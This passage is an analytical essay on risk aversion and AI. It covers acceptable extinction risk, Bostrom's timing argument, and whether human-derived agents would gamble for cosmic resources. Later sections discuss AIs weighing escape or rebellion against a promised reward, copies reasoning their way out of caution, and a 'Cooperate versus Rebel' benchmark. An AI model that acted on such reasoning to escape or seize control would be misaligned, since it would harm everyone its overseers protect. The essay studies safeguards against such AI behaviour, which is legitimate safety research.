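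If AI also halves mortality, the total discount rate falls to 0.05%. The future is then worth about eleven times as much, and the limit on acceptable risk is 91% at both values of γ. Part of this increase in value comes from population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. But a high limit doesn't require endless population growth. In a simpler example with no discounting, the same number of people are born each year, live for a fixed time and have constant well-being. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, so a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a risk of up to 50%.

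harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post, takes the next step and lets AI raise population growth too. With growth of 2% a year after AI instead of 1%, the accepted risk rises from 30% to 52%. At faster rates the planner would accept practically any risk, and harsimony notes that a society which kept making such choices would ensure its own ruin. The post then tries making the value of a larger population flatten. Using the logarithm of population gives a limit of 36%, and using a bounded function gives 8%.

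The 36% figure is unreliable because harsimony sets the present population to 1 for convenience. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so in the model the present world is no better than extinction. With a population of eight billion and Jones's other numbers, the limit at γ = 2 is about 10%. The bounded version is more robust, and it shows that a cautious planner needs a ceiling on the value of extra people as well as of extra consumption. Many people who would accept the ceiling on consumption would reject the one on people, for the reasons that Beckstead and Thomas, and also Wilkinson, discuss.

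Jones notes that the model also leaves out spending on safety, which could reduce the risk, and the option of waiting, which might be better than either using AI now or never using it. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk.

### The wager for people now alive

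The case for accepting a high risk becomes stronger if only people who already exist count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this point of view, which philosophers call person-affecting, and sets future generations aside. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the remaining risk of death would be about 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then increase life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

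(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

or x below about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be a third.

Bostrom compares the gamble to surgery for a fatal illness. He argues that Russian roulette is the wrong comparison because the player could have walked away healthy, whereas everyone now alive will die fairly soon without new medicine. This does distinguish the gamble from the bets for money, but the 97% figure also assumes that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the coming year.

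Bostrom doubts that people value every additional year of life equally. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even with $10,000 or an extra year of life added to the prize. Bostrom therefore uses a CRRA function over quality-adjusted years of life, with γ = 0.26, a value typical of studies in health economics. For someone choosing between 40 years of life and a gamble on 1,400, this lowers the highest acceptable risk of death only from 97% to 93%. The same person would refuse the coin toss if winning meant living 80 years, but accept it if winning meant 102.

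Like the survey question about doubling income, this coin toss can't show whether utility has a ceiling. Suppose the utility of t further years is t/(t + 40). A person with 40 years left then has half the maximum utility and would refuse the toss however long the lifespan offered. The person with γ = 0.26 also refuses when the prize is a doubling, and accepts only when it is much larger. The health studies measured choices over ordinary lifespans, so extending γ = 0.26 to 1,400 years is speculative.

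Impatience can produce the same refusals. Suppose someone discounts the future at 3% a year and faces a 2.5% annual chance of death, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. Their remaining life is worth 1/0.055, or about 18 years of life today. Even an endless life would be worth only 1/0.03, or about 33. They would therefore refuse any risk of death above 45%, however long a life they could gain, although they would enjoy each year as much as the last when it came. For a life expectancy of 1,400 years the limit is 44%, so a common discount rate lowers Bostrom's figure far more than the curvature does. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 72%, and it would approach 100% if life could improve without bound.

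Some people believe that a life has a natural length. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is unfortunate, but living much longer adds little. This would put a firm ceiling on the utility of lifespan. Bostrom suspects that people who hold the view are thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the next year highly, but weaker evidence about the value of the next thousand years.

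The 97% is the break-even risk when the only choice is between now and never, not a recommended level. If safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of its current level each year, then under Bostrom's formula someone facing a 50% risk should wait about nine years, until it has fallen to roughly 19%. Waiting longer would lose more lives to ordinary causes than it saved. In most of Bostrom's later models, short delays are best, ideally after the system exists and researchers can test it. Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise weighs the dangers of waiting against those of launching. It finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks.

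Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote its calculation in favour of acceleration even though the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible overall view and is worth studying separately. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also states that its analysis does not by itself support any policy.

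One of those moral problems arises because, as Bostrom notes, the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would then pass the test, since it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Almost everyone would call that mass murder. As with Cowen's bet, people who refuse such a launch may be objecting to what it does to the victims.

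A survey on acceptable AI risk would therefore have to ask about wealth and longer life separately. It could ask what chance of extinction people would accept for unlimited wealth with ordinary lifespans, and then for much longer lives with ordinary wealth. With γ = 2 and Jones's other assumptions, people should accept about a 7% chance for the wealth and 26% for a halved death rate. If they gave the same low answer to both questions, a ceiling on the utility of consumption could not fully explain their caution. Asking about a risk to the respondent alone would help show whether people were protecting their own lives or refusing to gamble with everyone else's.

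## Whether agents derived from humans would risk safety for cosmic resources

The decision to gamble on the far future may fall to governments, companies or AI systems instead of individual people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a person will typically not stake all their capital on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of expanding tenfold. Extra resources are worth less and less to people and governments, but this need not be true of an AI, which might therefore be more willing to take a risky course that could give it control of the world.

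Both of these examples are fair bets, since on average the person and the state would end up with what they have now. Anyone who is even slightly risk-averse, including an agent with log utility, would refuse them, so the refusals are not evidence of bounded utility. A better test would offer a state a 10% chance of a billion times its territory, but no government has faced that choice.

A government might refuse even that for reasons unrelated to its utility function. Bostrom mentions moral rules that forbid some acts whatever the payoff, a habit of settling for what is good enough, and the wish to live up to a social role. Conspirators also have to fear one another, which a single AI would not. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, 35 of the 60 can later exclude the remaining 25.

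The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world. One commenter on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014), an online reading group's summary of part of the book *Superintelligence*, argued that the country would have turned down a gamble with even odds of world dominance and its own destruction. That is plausible, but there were also strong moral and political reasons against a war of conquest. Another commenter doubted that a few bombs could have defeated the Soviet Union. American restraint in those years is therefore weak evidence about how a state would treat such a gamble.

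### AIs that are cheap to satisfy

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Carl Shulman (2010), a researcher on AI risk, proposes building caution into AI systems. He considers AIs that might be able to defeat humanity but could not be sure of it. Such an AI would weigh the expected utility of cooperating against that of an attack that could fail. Developers could make cooperation more attractive by building AIs that modest resources would satisfy, and by making promises of reward that the AIs would believe.

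A year later, Shulman argued in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that AIs with very different goals would nearly all be risk-averse about resources, and so would accept a credible offer unless they were very confident of winning a conflict.

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Anna Salamon describes an AI that can either try to escape or cooperate for a guaranteed reward. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. If being shut down has zero utility, the reward is enough when it has at least 80% of the utility of the universe. An AI whose utility is proportional to resources would demand four fifths of the universe. An AI with the bounded utility function w/(w + 1), where w is its wealth in millions of dollars, would accept $4 million.

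To test the claim that most goals lead to risk aversion, Salamon imagines an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe has room for that many copies, the AI prefers a trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of the whole universe. If the maximum would fill the whole universe, it prefers the 10% chance, which gives it a hundred billion times as many copies on average.

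A far higher maximum could make the AI cautious about ordinary resources. Suppose it sees a 1 in 10^20 chance that undiscovered physics would allow 10^200 copies. That chance is worth 10^180 copies on average, more than the ordinary universe could hold, so the AI cares mainly about making the discovery. If having the whole universe would not improve its chances much over having a well-funded laboratory, it would have little reason to take risks for more resources. But an AI might equally conclude that it needs every available galaxy for its experiments, so the claim that nearly all goals lead to caution is doubtful.

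Salamon also acknowledges that a larger reward will not help if an AI thinks its escape is more likely to succeed than humans are to keep their promise. Even an AI with bounded utility may then prefer to escape.

### The argument from human caution

An agent derived from humans, such as an uploaded mind, a human institution or an AI trained on human data, might be cautious without anyone designing it to be. The argument for expecting this has five premises:

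- People refuse gambles that risk everything for an enormous prize.
- They refuse because of what they value, and not by mistake.
- They are as cautious about impartial value (how good an outcome is for everyone) as they are about their own wealth.
- Agents derived from humans keep this caution.
- Competition does not give power to the agents that are least cautious.

If all five are true, these agents would not accept a serious risk of ruin to gain cosmic resources, meaning the matter and energy a civilization could reach by expanding into space. How much risk counts as serious depends on their utility curve.

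### What a cosmic prize is worth

Let ruin have a utility of 0, the present a utility of 6, as in Jones's calibration, and the prize be 10^20 times present resources. Under log utility, the prize has a utility of 6 + ln(10^20), or about 52, so the maximum acceptable risk is 1 − 6/52, or about 88%. At γ = 2, the prize has a utility of almost exactly 7, and the maximum acceptable risk falls to 14%. At γ = 3, the maximum risk is 8%.

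These figures apply if people who decline the gamble stay at their present level forever. The last two columns of the table show the maximum if people first became ten or a thousand times richer without risk, and then decided whether to gamble for the same prize.

| γ | Ceiling | Gamble now | Gamble once ten times richer | Gamble once a thousand times richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 88% | 84% | 75% |
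| 1.01 | yes | 86% | 81% | 70% |
| 2 | yes | 14% | 1.4% | 0.014% |
| 3 | yes | 7.7% | 0.08% | 1 in 13 million |

As with bets for money, an upper bound on utility deters an agent from large risks only if the agent is already near that bound. The agent with γ = 1.01, whose utility is bounded, would still accept an 86% risk of ruin.

At γ = 2, an agent would accept a risk of up to 13% to become ten times richer, and only about one percentage point more to gain the rest of the universe as well. Such an agent might gamble to escape ordinary scarcity, but once rich it would risk hardly anything for distant galaxies.

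The exact size of the prize matters little, even under log utility. *Superintelligence 8*, another post from the reading group, gives Bostrom's estimate that cosmic resources could support at least 10^58 emulated human lives, about 10^48 times the number of people alive today. If the prize were 10^48 times present resources, the maximum under log utility would rise from 88% to 95%.

An agent that can wait may have no reason to gamble yet, even if its utility is proportional to resources. Suppose a century's delay would put one millionth of the reachable resources permanently out of range. The agent would still wait if a century of safety research could reduce the risk of ruin by more than about one in a million. The same agent would accept almost any risk if it had to act now or never. Bostrom notes that very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view, which counts future generations,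 if they reduce the risk of extinction.

### Whether refusals express values

There is little direct evidence of how people respond to prizes on this scale. Salamon cites Posner, who, writing about catastrophic risks, asked people to choose between the certainty of a happy life in the United States and a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10^100) years. Most apparently chose the happy life, though Salamon would take the chance.

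A choice between 40 more years of happy life and a 10% chance of a googol years is a much better test of bounded utility than a chance to double someone's capital, because an agent with log utility would gamble on the googol years. If t further years have a utility of ln(1 + t), then 40 years have a utility of 3.7 and a googol years have a utility of 230. A 10% chance of a googol years therefore has an expected utility of 23, about six times the utility of the 40 years.

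The answers still don't show that utility is bounded. Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year would also refuse the gamble, as would someone who doubts that a superhuman being would still be them. Nobody can imagine a googol years, so people may treat the prize as "a very long time". If that is why they refuse, their refusal is a mistake, and an uploaded mind with thousands of years to think might correct it.

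Forethought argues that agents could remain extremely cautious even after reflection. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so nobody can exploit it with a series of trades that each look good to it but together leave it worse off. It might prefer a chance of a few hundred dollars to a slightly lower chance of owning the universe, but its own preferences give it no reason to change.

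People choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. A reflective person would have to resolve such conflicts, and could become more or less cautious as a result. Many people would refuse an extreme gamble today, but they might choose differently after a thousand years of thought.

### Wealth, lives and galaxies

Someone who is cautious about personal wealth need not be as cautious about how many other people receive good lives. One person can use only so many houses, but the billionth person to receive a good life benefits as much as the first.

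People are nonetheless cautious when they choose for others. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students about a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while another had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saved nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. But when the researchers described the same programmes to other students by the number who would die, 78% chose the gamble. Since the outcomes were identical, neither result is much evidence of how the value of lives changes with their number.

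Other studies find that people hardly respond to numbers. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Taken literally, these answers imply a utility function that is almost flat beyond the first 2,000 birds. However, each person saw only one of the numbers, and probably named a sum that felt right for a good cause. Most would surely agree that saving 200,000 birds is much better than saving 2,000.

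People may seem cautious about impartial value only because large numbers mean little to them. If so, their caution is a mistake by their own standards, and an agent that inherited their values but understood numbers better would not share it. This is a problem for the argument from human caution.

Some people already value each further galaxy as much as the last. Sam Bankman-Fried's answers about doubling the Earth came close to this view, and Wilkinson defends accepting gambles with a small chance of enormous moral value. People who hold this view are probably a small minority, but many others may hold a weak version of it alongside their personal wants.

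Even a very weak concern for the resources available to everyone would change the result. Suppose the utility of someone with γ = 2 also includes a term that adds 5 × 10^−20 for each multiple of everyone's present resources. No choice on Earth could reveal this term, but at 10^20 times present resources it adds 5, which raises the utility of the prize from 7 to 12 and the maximum acceptable risk from 14% to 50%. If the term were a hundred times larger, it would still be undetectable on Earth, and the maximum would be almost 99%.

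People may not combine their concerns by adding them up like this. Someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity usually does so whether the charity could help a thousand people or a billion, and would not let giving take over the rest of their life because the numbers were large. Such a person gives impartial concern only limited weight in the decision. Still, the calculation shows that even complete knowledge of how someone gambles with money would not rule out a concern that dominates at cosmic scale. Extending caution from personal wealth to impartial value is therefore the weakest step in the argument.

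### Repeated bets and many copies

Uploads and AI systems can exist in many copies, and copies might accept together a gamble that each would refuse alone. The economist Paul Samuelson criticized a similar idea in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He had offered some lunch companions a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One declined, saying "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain," but offered to take a hundred such bets. A hundred tosses win $5,000 on average and lose money only about once in 2,300 times.

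Samuelson proved that refusing one toss but accepting a series of 100 can be inconsistent. Suppose a person would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth that the series could bring them to. However the first 99 tosses turn out, they would rather skip the hundredth, so they prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning, they prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. If they maximize expected utility, they must therefore refuse the whole series.

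Samuelson warns in a footnote that the theorem does not cover someone who would accept the toss if they were wealthier. Suppose a person values every dollar above their starting wealth equally, but counts each dollar below it as 2.25 dollars. They refuse one toss because the $100 loss counts as $225, but they accept a hundred because they will almost certainly finish ahead. Ross (1999) shows in *Adding Risks* that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common.

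An agent with log utility needs more wealth to accept a longer series of bets. It needs more than $200 to take one of Samuelson's tosses, and about $250 to take two. *Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers with decreasing absolute risk aversion* shows that the wealth required rises with the number of bets for agents who become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer. Such an agent, if too poor to accept one bet, would also reject a hundred.

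Copies are in a different position because each brings its own wealth. Suppose an agent with log utility and $100,000 is offered a coin toss that would either lose it $50,000 or win it $90,000. It would refuse, because the prize would have to be at least $100,000 for the bet to be worth taking. Now suppose a hundred copies of this agent, each with $100,000, are each offered their own toss, and they care only about their total wealth. If they all bet, the total rises on average from $10 million to $12 million, and the chance that it falls is about 1 in 570, so they should all agree to bet.

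Copies of an AI may not need to communicate, because each knows that the others reason exactly as it does and so may treat its own decision as a decision for all of them. Forethought describes this many-copies argument, which it traces partly to Wilkinson, as a possible way for AIs to reason themselves out of risk aversion.

CARA agents are an exception. With α = 0.01 per thousand dollars, a CARA agent refuses the toss because it would increase the expected gap between the agent's utility and the ceiling by 2.8%. Each independent toss multiplies the expected gap by the same factor, so a hundred tosses would increase it about fifteenfold. A group of CARA copies therefore refuses whatever each copy would refuse alone. This is one reason Forethought recommends CARA for AI systems.

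Copies can greatly increase the risk a civilization would accept for a cosmic prize. With γ = 2, one civilization alone would accept a 14% risk of ruin for 10^20 times its resources. The limit is much higher if there are a thousand similar civilizations in distant galaxies and each cares about the average across all of them. If they all gamble independently, a single success raises the average so much that its utility is almost exactly 7. The gamble is then worthwhile if the chance that every civilization fails is below 1/7. Each would therefore accept any risk r with r^1000 < 1/7, or up to about 99.8%. With ten civilizations the limit would be 82%.

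This works only if the agents care about civilizations they will never meet as much as their own, which few people do, and if the risks are independent. If a thousand uploads live on one planet and a misaligned AI would destroy them all, their gambles succeed or fail together, so the limit is still 14% and having many copies is no reason to accept the risk.

### Uploads, institutions and trained AI

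An uploaded mind, meaning a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, would be the closest to its human original. If the emulation were accurate, the upload would at first have the same attitude to risk as the person. But an upload with backup copies could survive accidents that would kill a human, and might get used to taking risks that would lose it only a few hours of memory. That habit would be dangerous in a gamble that could destroy the backups too. Whoever ran the uploads might also prefer bold ones, and could get them by choosing bold people to copy or by altering the emulations.

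Institutions often take risks that their members would refuse, and for good reason. Suppose a thousand people have $100,000 each and log utility. None of them would accept a coin toss that loses $50,000 or wins $90,000 alone. If they form a company and share the result, each stands to lose $50 or win $90, and they all accept. Samuelson calls this subdividing a risk, and considers it the truth behind the saying that there is safety in numbers.

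The risk of extinction can't be divided among people. A company with a million shareholders can spread a financial loss so thinly that nobody notices, but if its product kills everyone, every shareholder dies. An institution that treats all risks like financial ones would accept far more danger than its members want. Limited liability makes this worse, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while other people bear the rest of the harm. Institutions can also be more cautious than individuals, for instance when several officials must approve a decision and each can block it. An institution made up of humans could therefore be more or less cautious than its members.

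The link to human risk aversion is weakest for AI trained on human data. Human writing includes both insurance advice and arguments for gambling with the whole world, and a system that can predict people's choices may not make the same choices. Developers then train it further to complete tasks, which may unintentionally reward boldness or caution. Forethought suggests that risk aversion is a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world, but recommends deliberately training it into AIs instead of expecting them to inherit it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) begins to test experimentally whether caution learned on small gambles extends to astronomical ones.

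### Conquerors, founders and AI developers

History includes many people who did risk everything for an enormous prize. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each attacked an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, and commenters in the KatjaGrace discussion use them as examples of small groups seizing great power. (Others point out that they had many local allies and that European diseases killed their opponents.)

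Such people could still have had bounded utility. An adventurer with γ = 2 and a quarter of the consumption that Jones's calibration starts from would have a present utility of 7 − 4 = 3, and so would accept a 57% risk of death for unlimited wealth. With a sixth of that consumption, they would accept 86%. Conquest was also a smaller gamble for the Spanish state, which would have survived the loss of either expedition. We remember the adventurers who won, which makes successful recklessness look more common than it was.

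Company founders are weaker counterexamples because most risk their savings and a few years of work, and they can find a job if the company fails. An agent with log utility and good career prospects would often take that bet, as would many agents with bounded utility.

AI developers are a more serious challenge, because some keep building AI while warning that it could cause human extinction. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that in October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Franzen (2026) describes two warnings from the previous month in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment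 science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

Even if 10% were the risk in a freely chosen gamble, accepting it would not require unbounded utility. An agent with γ = 2, whose utility is bounded, would accept a risk of up to 14%, although one with γ = 3 would accept only up to 8%. Hubinger's figure is also a personal estimate of the danger from AI in general, not of the danger one company adds.

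Rivalry makes it harder still to infer what developers want, because it can change a developer's choice without changing its values. Suppose a developer with γ = 2 thinks that building a powerful AI carries a 20% risk of extinction and that success would bring it a nearly unlimited prize. The prize has a utility of 7 and the present has a utility of 6. If it were the only developer, it would decline, since building has an expected utility of 80% of 7, or 5.6. Now suppose a rival will build the AI and take the prize if the developer declines, so that declining reduces the risk only to 18%. Declining then has an expected utility of 82% of 6, or about 4.9, which is less than 5.6, so the developer builds the AI.

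Whether a developer should decline depends on how much its restraint would reduce the total risk. In this example, declining is better only if it would cut the risk from 20% to below about 7%. A developer can therefore justify going ahead by claiming that its rivals are unstoppable, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it believes this.

Some public statements fit the rivalry explanation. Franzen also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September 2026 calling on laboratories and governments to pace AI development together. Someone who wanted the gamble for its own sake would have little reason to ask for this, although asking risks little if others are unlikely to agree. Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the danger in the same week that laboratory staff called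 for limits. Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reports that his priority was to keep the United States ahead of China.

Developers have other motives too. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic presented its share sale as a step toward reducing the dangers of AI. Its founders may sincerely believe that the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier, but they also stand to become very rich. A founder who goes ahead with development receives a large part of the gains and bears only their own share of a risk that falls on everyone. Founders can have all these motives without caring about distant galaxies, so their conduct is poor evidence about how people value cosmic resources and much better evidence that people with cautious preferences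 do not always act cautiously.

Competition can also select for recklessness even if most agents are cautious and remain so. If each of a hundred developers has an independent 1% chance of being willing to accept an extreme risk, the chance that at least one is willing is 63%. When any one of them can endanger everyone, the danger to everyone depends on the most reckless developer. Agents who value each additional galaxy equally would also bid the most for distant resources, so they could end up controlling most of those resources even if such agents were rare.

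The outcome depends on who suffers the losses. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 agents with equal resources each take an independent gamble with a 90% chance of ruin and a 10% chance of multiplying their resources by 10^20. If each loser ruins only itself, about ten gamblers win and own practically everything, while the 900 cautious agents keep what they had. If one loss destroys everyone, the chance that anybody survives all 100 gambles is 1 in 10^100.

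## Risk attitudes of language models at small and astronomical stakes

Language models are the easiest human-derived agents to test, because a researcher can test one on thousands of gambles at any stakes, then retrain it and repeat the tests. Most studies so far have used small imaginary sums, so they have the same limits as laboratory experiments on people. In 2026, researchers also began to test models on imaginary prizes far larger than the world economy.

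### Caution over small sums

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, to choose repeatedly between two investment portfolios. The portfolios' average annual returns ranged from 2% to 18%, and their standard deviations (a measure of how widely returns vary) from 10% to 55%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

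All twelve models were risk-averse. Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function r − βr², where r is the return in per cent, and found values of β from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. With these values, Qwen3-8B would choose an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 30% over an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and Ministral 3 would choose the 5% return.

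If the portfolio is everything the agent owns, these values correspond to a γ of about 0.6 and 2.3 at present wealth. As with people, the estimates fall on both sides of 1. Every model's fitted curve has a ceiling, but only because any curve of this form has a peak. Ministral 3's curve peaks at a return of 44%, beyond which, according to the fit, extra money would make the model worse off.

Companies usually train language models to give answers that people consider helpful and harmless, which may make the models more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested this on Mistral 7B, a small open model that was mostly risk-neutral at first. After they trained it on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, 98% of its responses were risk-averse, and telling it to enjoy risk did not easily reverse the change. It also invested less than before in an asset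 with an even chance of doubling or losing the money, whether it had $10 or $500. But this asset gains nothing on average, so a risk-averse agent should invest nothing whether its risk-aversion coefficient γ is 0.1 or 10, and the test therefore can't show how sharply the model's utility curves or whether it is bounded.

Comparisons with people give mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and o1-mini to answer as survey respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. They gave the models each person's age, gender, education and income. Both models chose more cautiously than the real respondents. However, the models were predicting other people's choices, so the result may show only that they overestimate people's caution.

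*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports results from a game in which players open boxes for money and lose everything if they open the one with a bomb. GPT and Llama were more cautious than people, while DeepSeek and Qwen were less cautious. DeepSeek and Qwen usually opened half the boxes, which gives the highest average payoff, so they may have treated the game as a maths problem. Training on human preferences can evidently make a model more cautious, but it doesn't make every model more cautious than people.

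### How consistent the choices are

The models in Buchanan and Foster's study never preferred a portfolio with a lower return and more risk, and their preferences were rarely cyclical. But many favoured one position on the list even when the two portfolios were identical. Adding a third, clearly worse portfolio also changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two over the other.

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small models a standard questionnaire on financial risk, and all six had average scores. Their choices between lotteries were less alike. The best-fitting utility function predicted 94% of the choices made by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been trained to follow instructions, but only 60% of those made by a related model trained to reason at length, where guessing would get about half right. The attitudes were also easy to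 change. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23 on the questionnaire with a neutral prompt, 45 when told to be aggressive and 16 when told to be cautious.

Even a single model can look consistent on one task and not on another. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory captured how Gemma-2-9B-Instruct chose between gambles with three outcomes. Yet Buchanan and Foster's simple curve explained 91% of the variation in the same model's preferences between portfolios. Extrapolating from such data to enormous prizes would be even less reliable than extrapolating from people's choices.

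### A salary against the universe

A developer might instead choose a risk attitude and train a model to have it. Buchanan and Foster did this for portfolios, training a Llama model towards two target values of β and recovering both almost exactly on new questions in the same format. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that developers train AIs towards CARA utility over their own wealth, so that an AI with goals its developers did not intend would rather take a salary than rebel. Shulman had suggested deals of this kind years earlier.

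In their main example, α is 0.01 per dollar. The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. If it cooperates, humans promise to pay it x dollars, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will. The ceiling on utility is 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5. Cooperating has an expected utility of

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)).

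A 51% chance of $394 has an expected utility of 0.51 × 0.9806, or just over 0.5, so the AI prefers it to a 50% chance of the universe. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would need the 51% chance to be for about 98% of the universe.

More generally, if p is the chance of payment and q the chance that rebellion succeeds, the AI cooperates for any sum above

(1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)).

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of payment | Sum needed, α = 0.01 | Sum needed, α = 0.000001 |
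|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | $22 | $0.22 million |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | $3.94 million |
| 50% | 90% | $82 | $0.81 million |
| 90% | 99% | $240 | $2.4 million |
| 99% | 90% | no sum | no sum |

These are present values. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. The same AI would need about $2 to do a task that lowered its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would need almost 2% of the universe for the same task.

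A much higher α would create a different problem. Suppose the AI could either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or work for a 51% chance of $394. With α = 0.01 it would choose to work, but with α above about 0.07 it would steal.

### Nearly neutral at $1,000

The smaller coefficient in the table, α = 0.000001, gives less peculiar preferences. An agent with this coefficient is almost risk-neutral over $1,000, but its utility is still bounded. In the main example it would cooperate for $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for the work of a very capable AI.

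However, developers could not teach or check this attitude with small gambles. This agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at only about an eighth of a cent less than $50. It would make the same choice as a risk-neutral agent in almost every affordable test, even though the two would value a gamble on the universe very differently. An agent with α = 0.01 would value the $100 gamble at $38, so developers could detect its caution with inexpensive tests.

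The larger coefficient therefore relies on the logic of Rabin's theorem. Rabin considered it absurd that someone who always refuses small favourable bets would also refuse to risk slightly more for any prize. Thornley and MacAskill want an AI to have this preference. With α = 0.01, it would refuse any bet with an even chance of losing $70, whatever it could win. The inference from small bets to large ones fails in people because they don't apply one utility curve to all their wealth. Language models may not either, even after training.

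### From $100 to a googol dollars

Zhang and colleagues tested whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to follow CARA utility with α = 0.01 on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on prizes of up to about $10^100.

Such sums make no sense as money, and the models' responses tended to include this objection. The researchers therefore told the models to treat the figures as quantities of resources, so that $10^70 would buy 10^60 times what $10 billion buys today. Each astronomical question offered a choice between "Cooperate", which gave a better chance of a smaller prize, and "Rebel", which gave a lower chance of a vast one.

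| Method | What the researchers did | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Tested the original model | about 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trained it to imitate worked answers that follow the CARA formula | about 70% |
| Tie training | Did the same, but included questions with equally good best options | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | Trained it to favour CARA answers over answers that maximize the average payout | 52% |
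| Activation steering | Added a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it answered | 39% |

The original model's 2% is compatible with Buchanan and Foster's finding that Qwen3-8B is risk-averse. A model can be mildly cautious over portfolios and still gamble on a vast prize, and the two studies also used different methods to elicit answers.

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The caution partly carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money. The researchers also trained a reward model, which scores answers for use in further training. It rated risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs, though recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one.

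They reasonably conclude that caution can carry over from low stakes to astronomical ones, but not yet consistently enough to be a reliable safeguard. If an AI had ten independent opportunities to rebel and a 30% chance of taking each, it would have a 97% chance of taking at least one. Real opportunities would not be independent, but a 30% failure rate is still too high for a safeguard against takeover.

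The distance of 98 orders of magnitude is also less impressive than it sounds, because with α = 0.01, $1,000 already gives the target agent 99.995% of its maximum utility, so it values $10,000 and a googol dollars almost equally. A model could also pass many of the questions without having learned a utility curve, by always choosing the option most likely to pay something. The benchmark therefore includes questions in which the safest option is too cautious.

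The target is far more cautious than most people would be. In one medium-stakes question, which Dhoot and colleagues reproduce, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles:

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything
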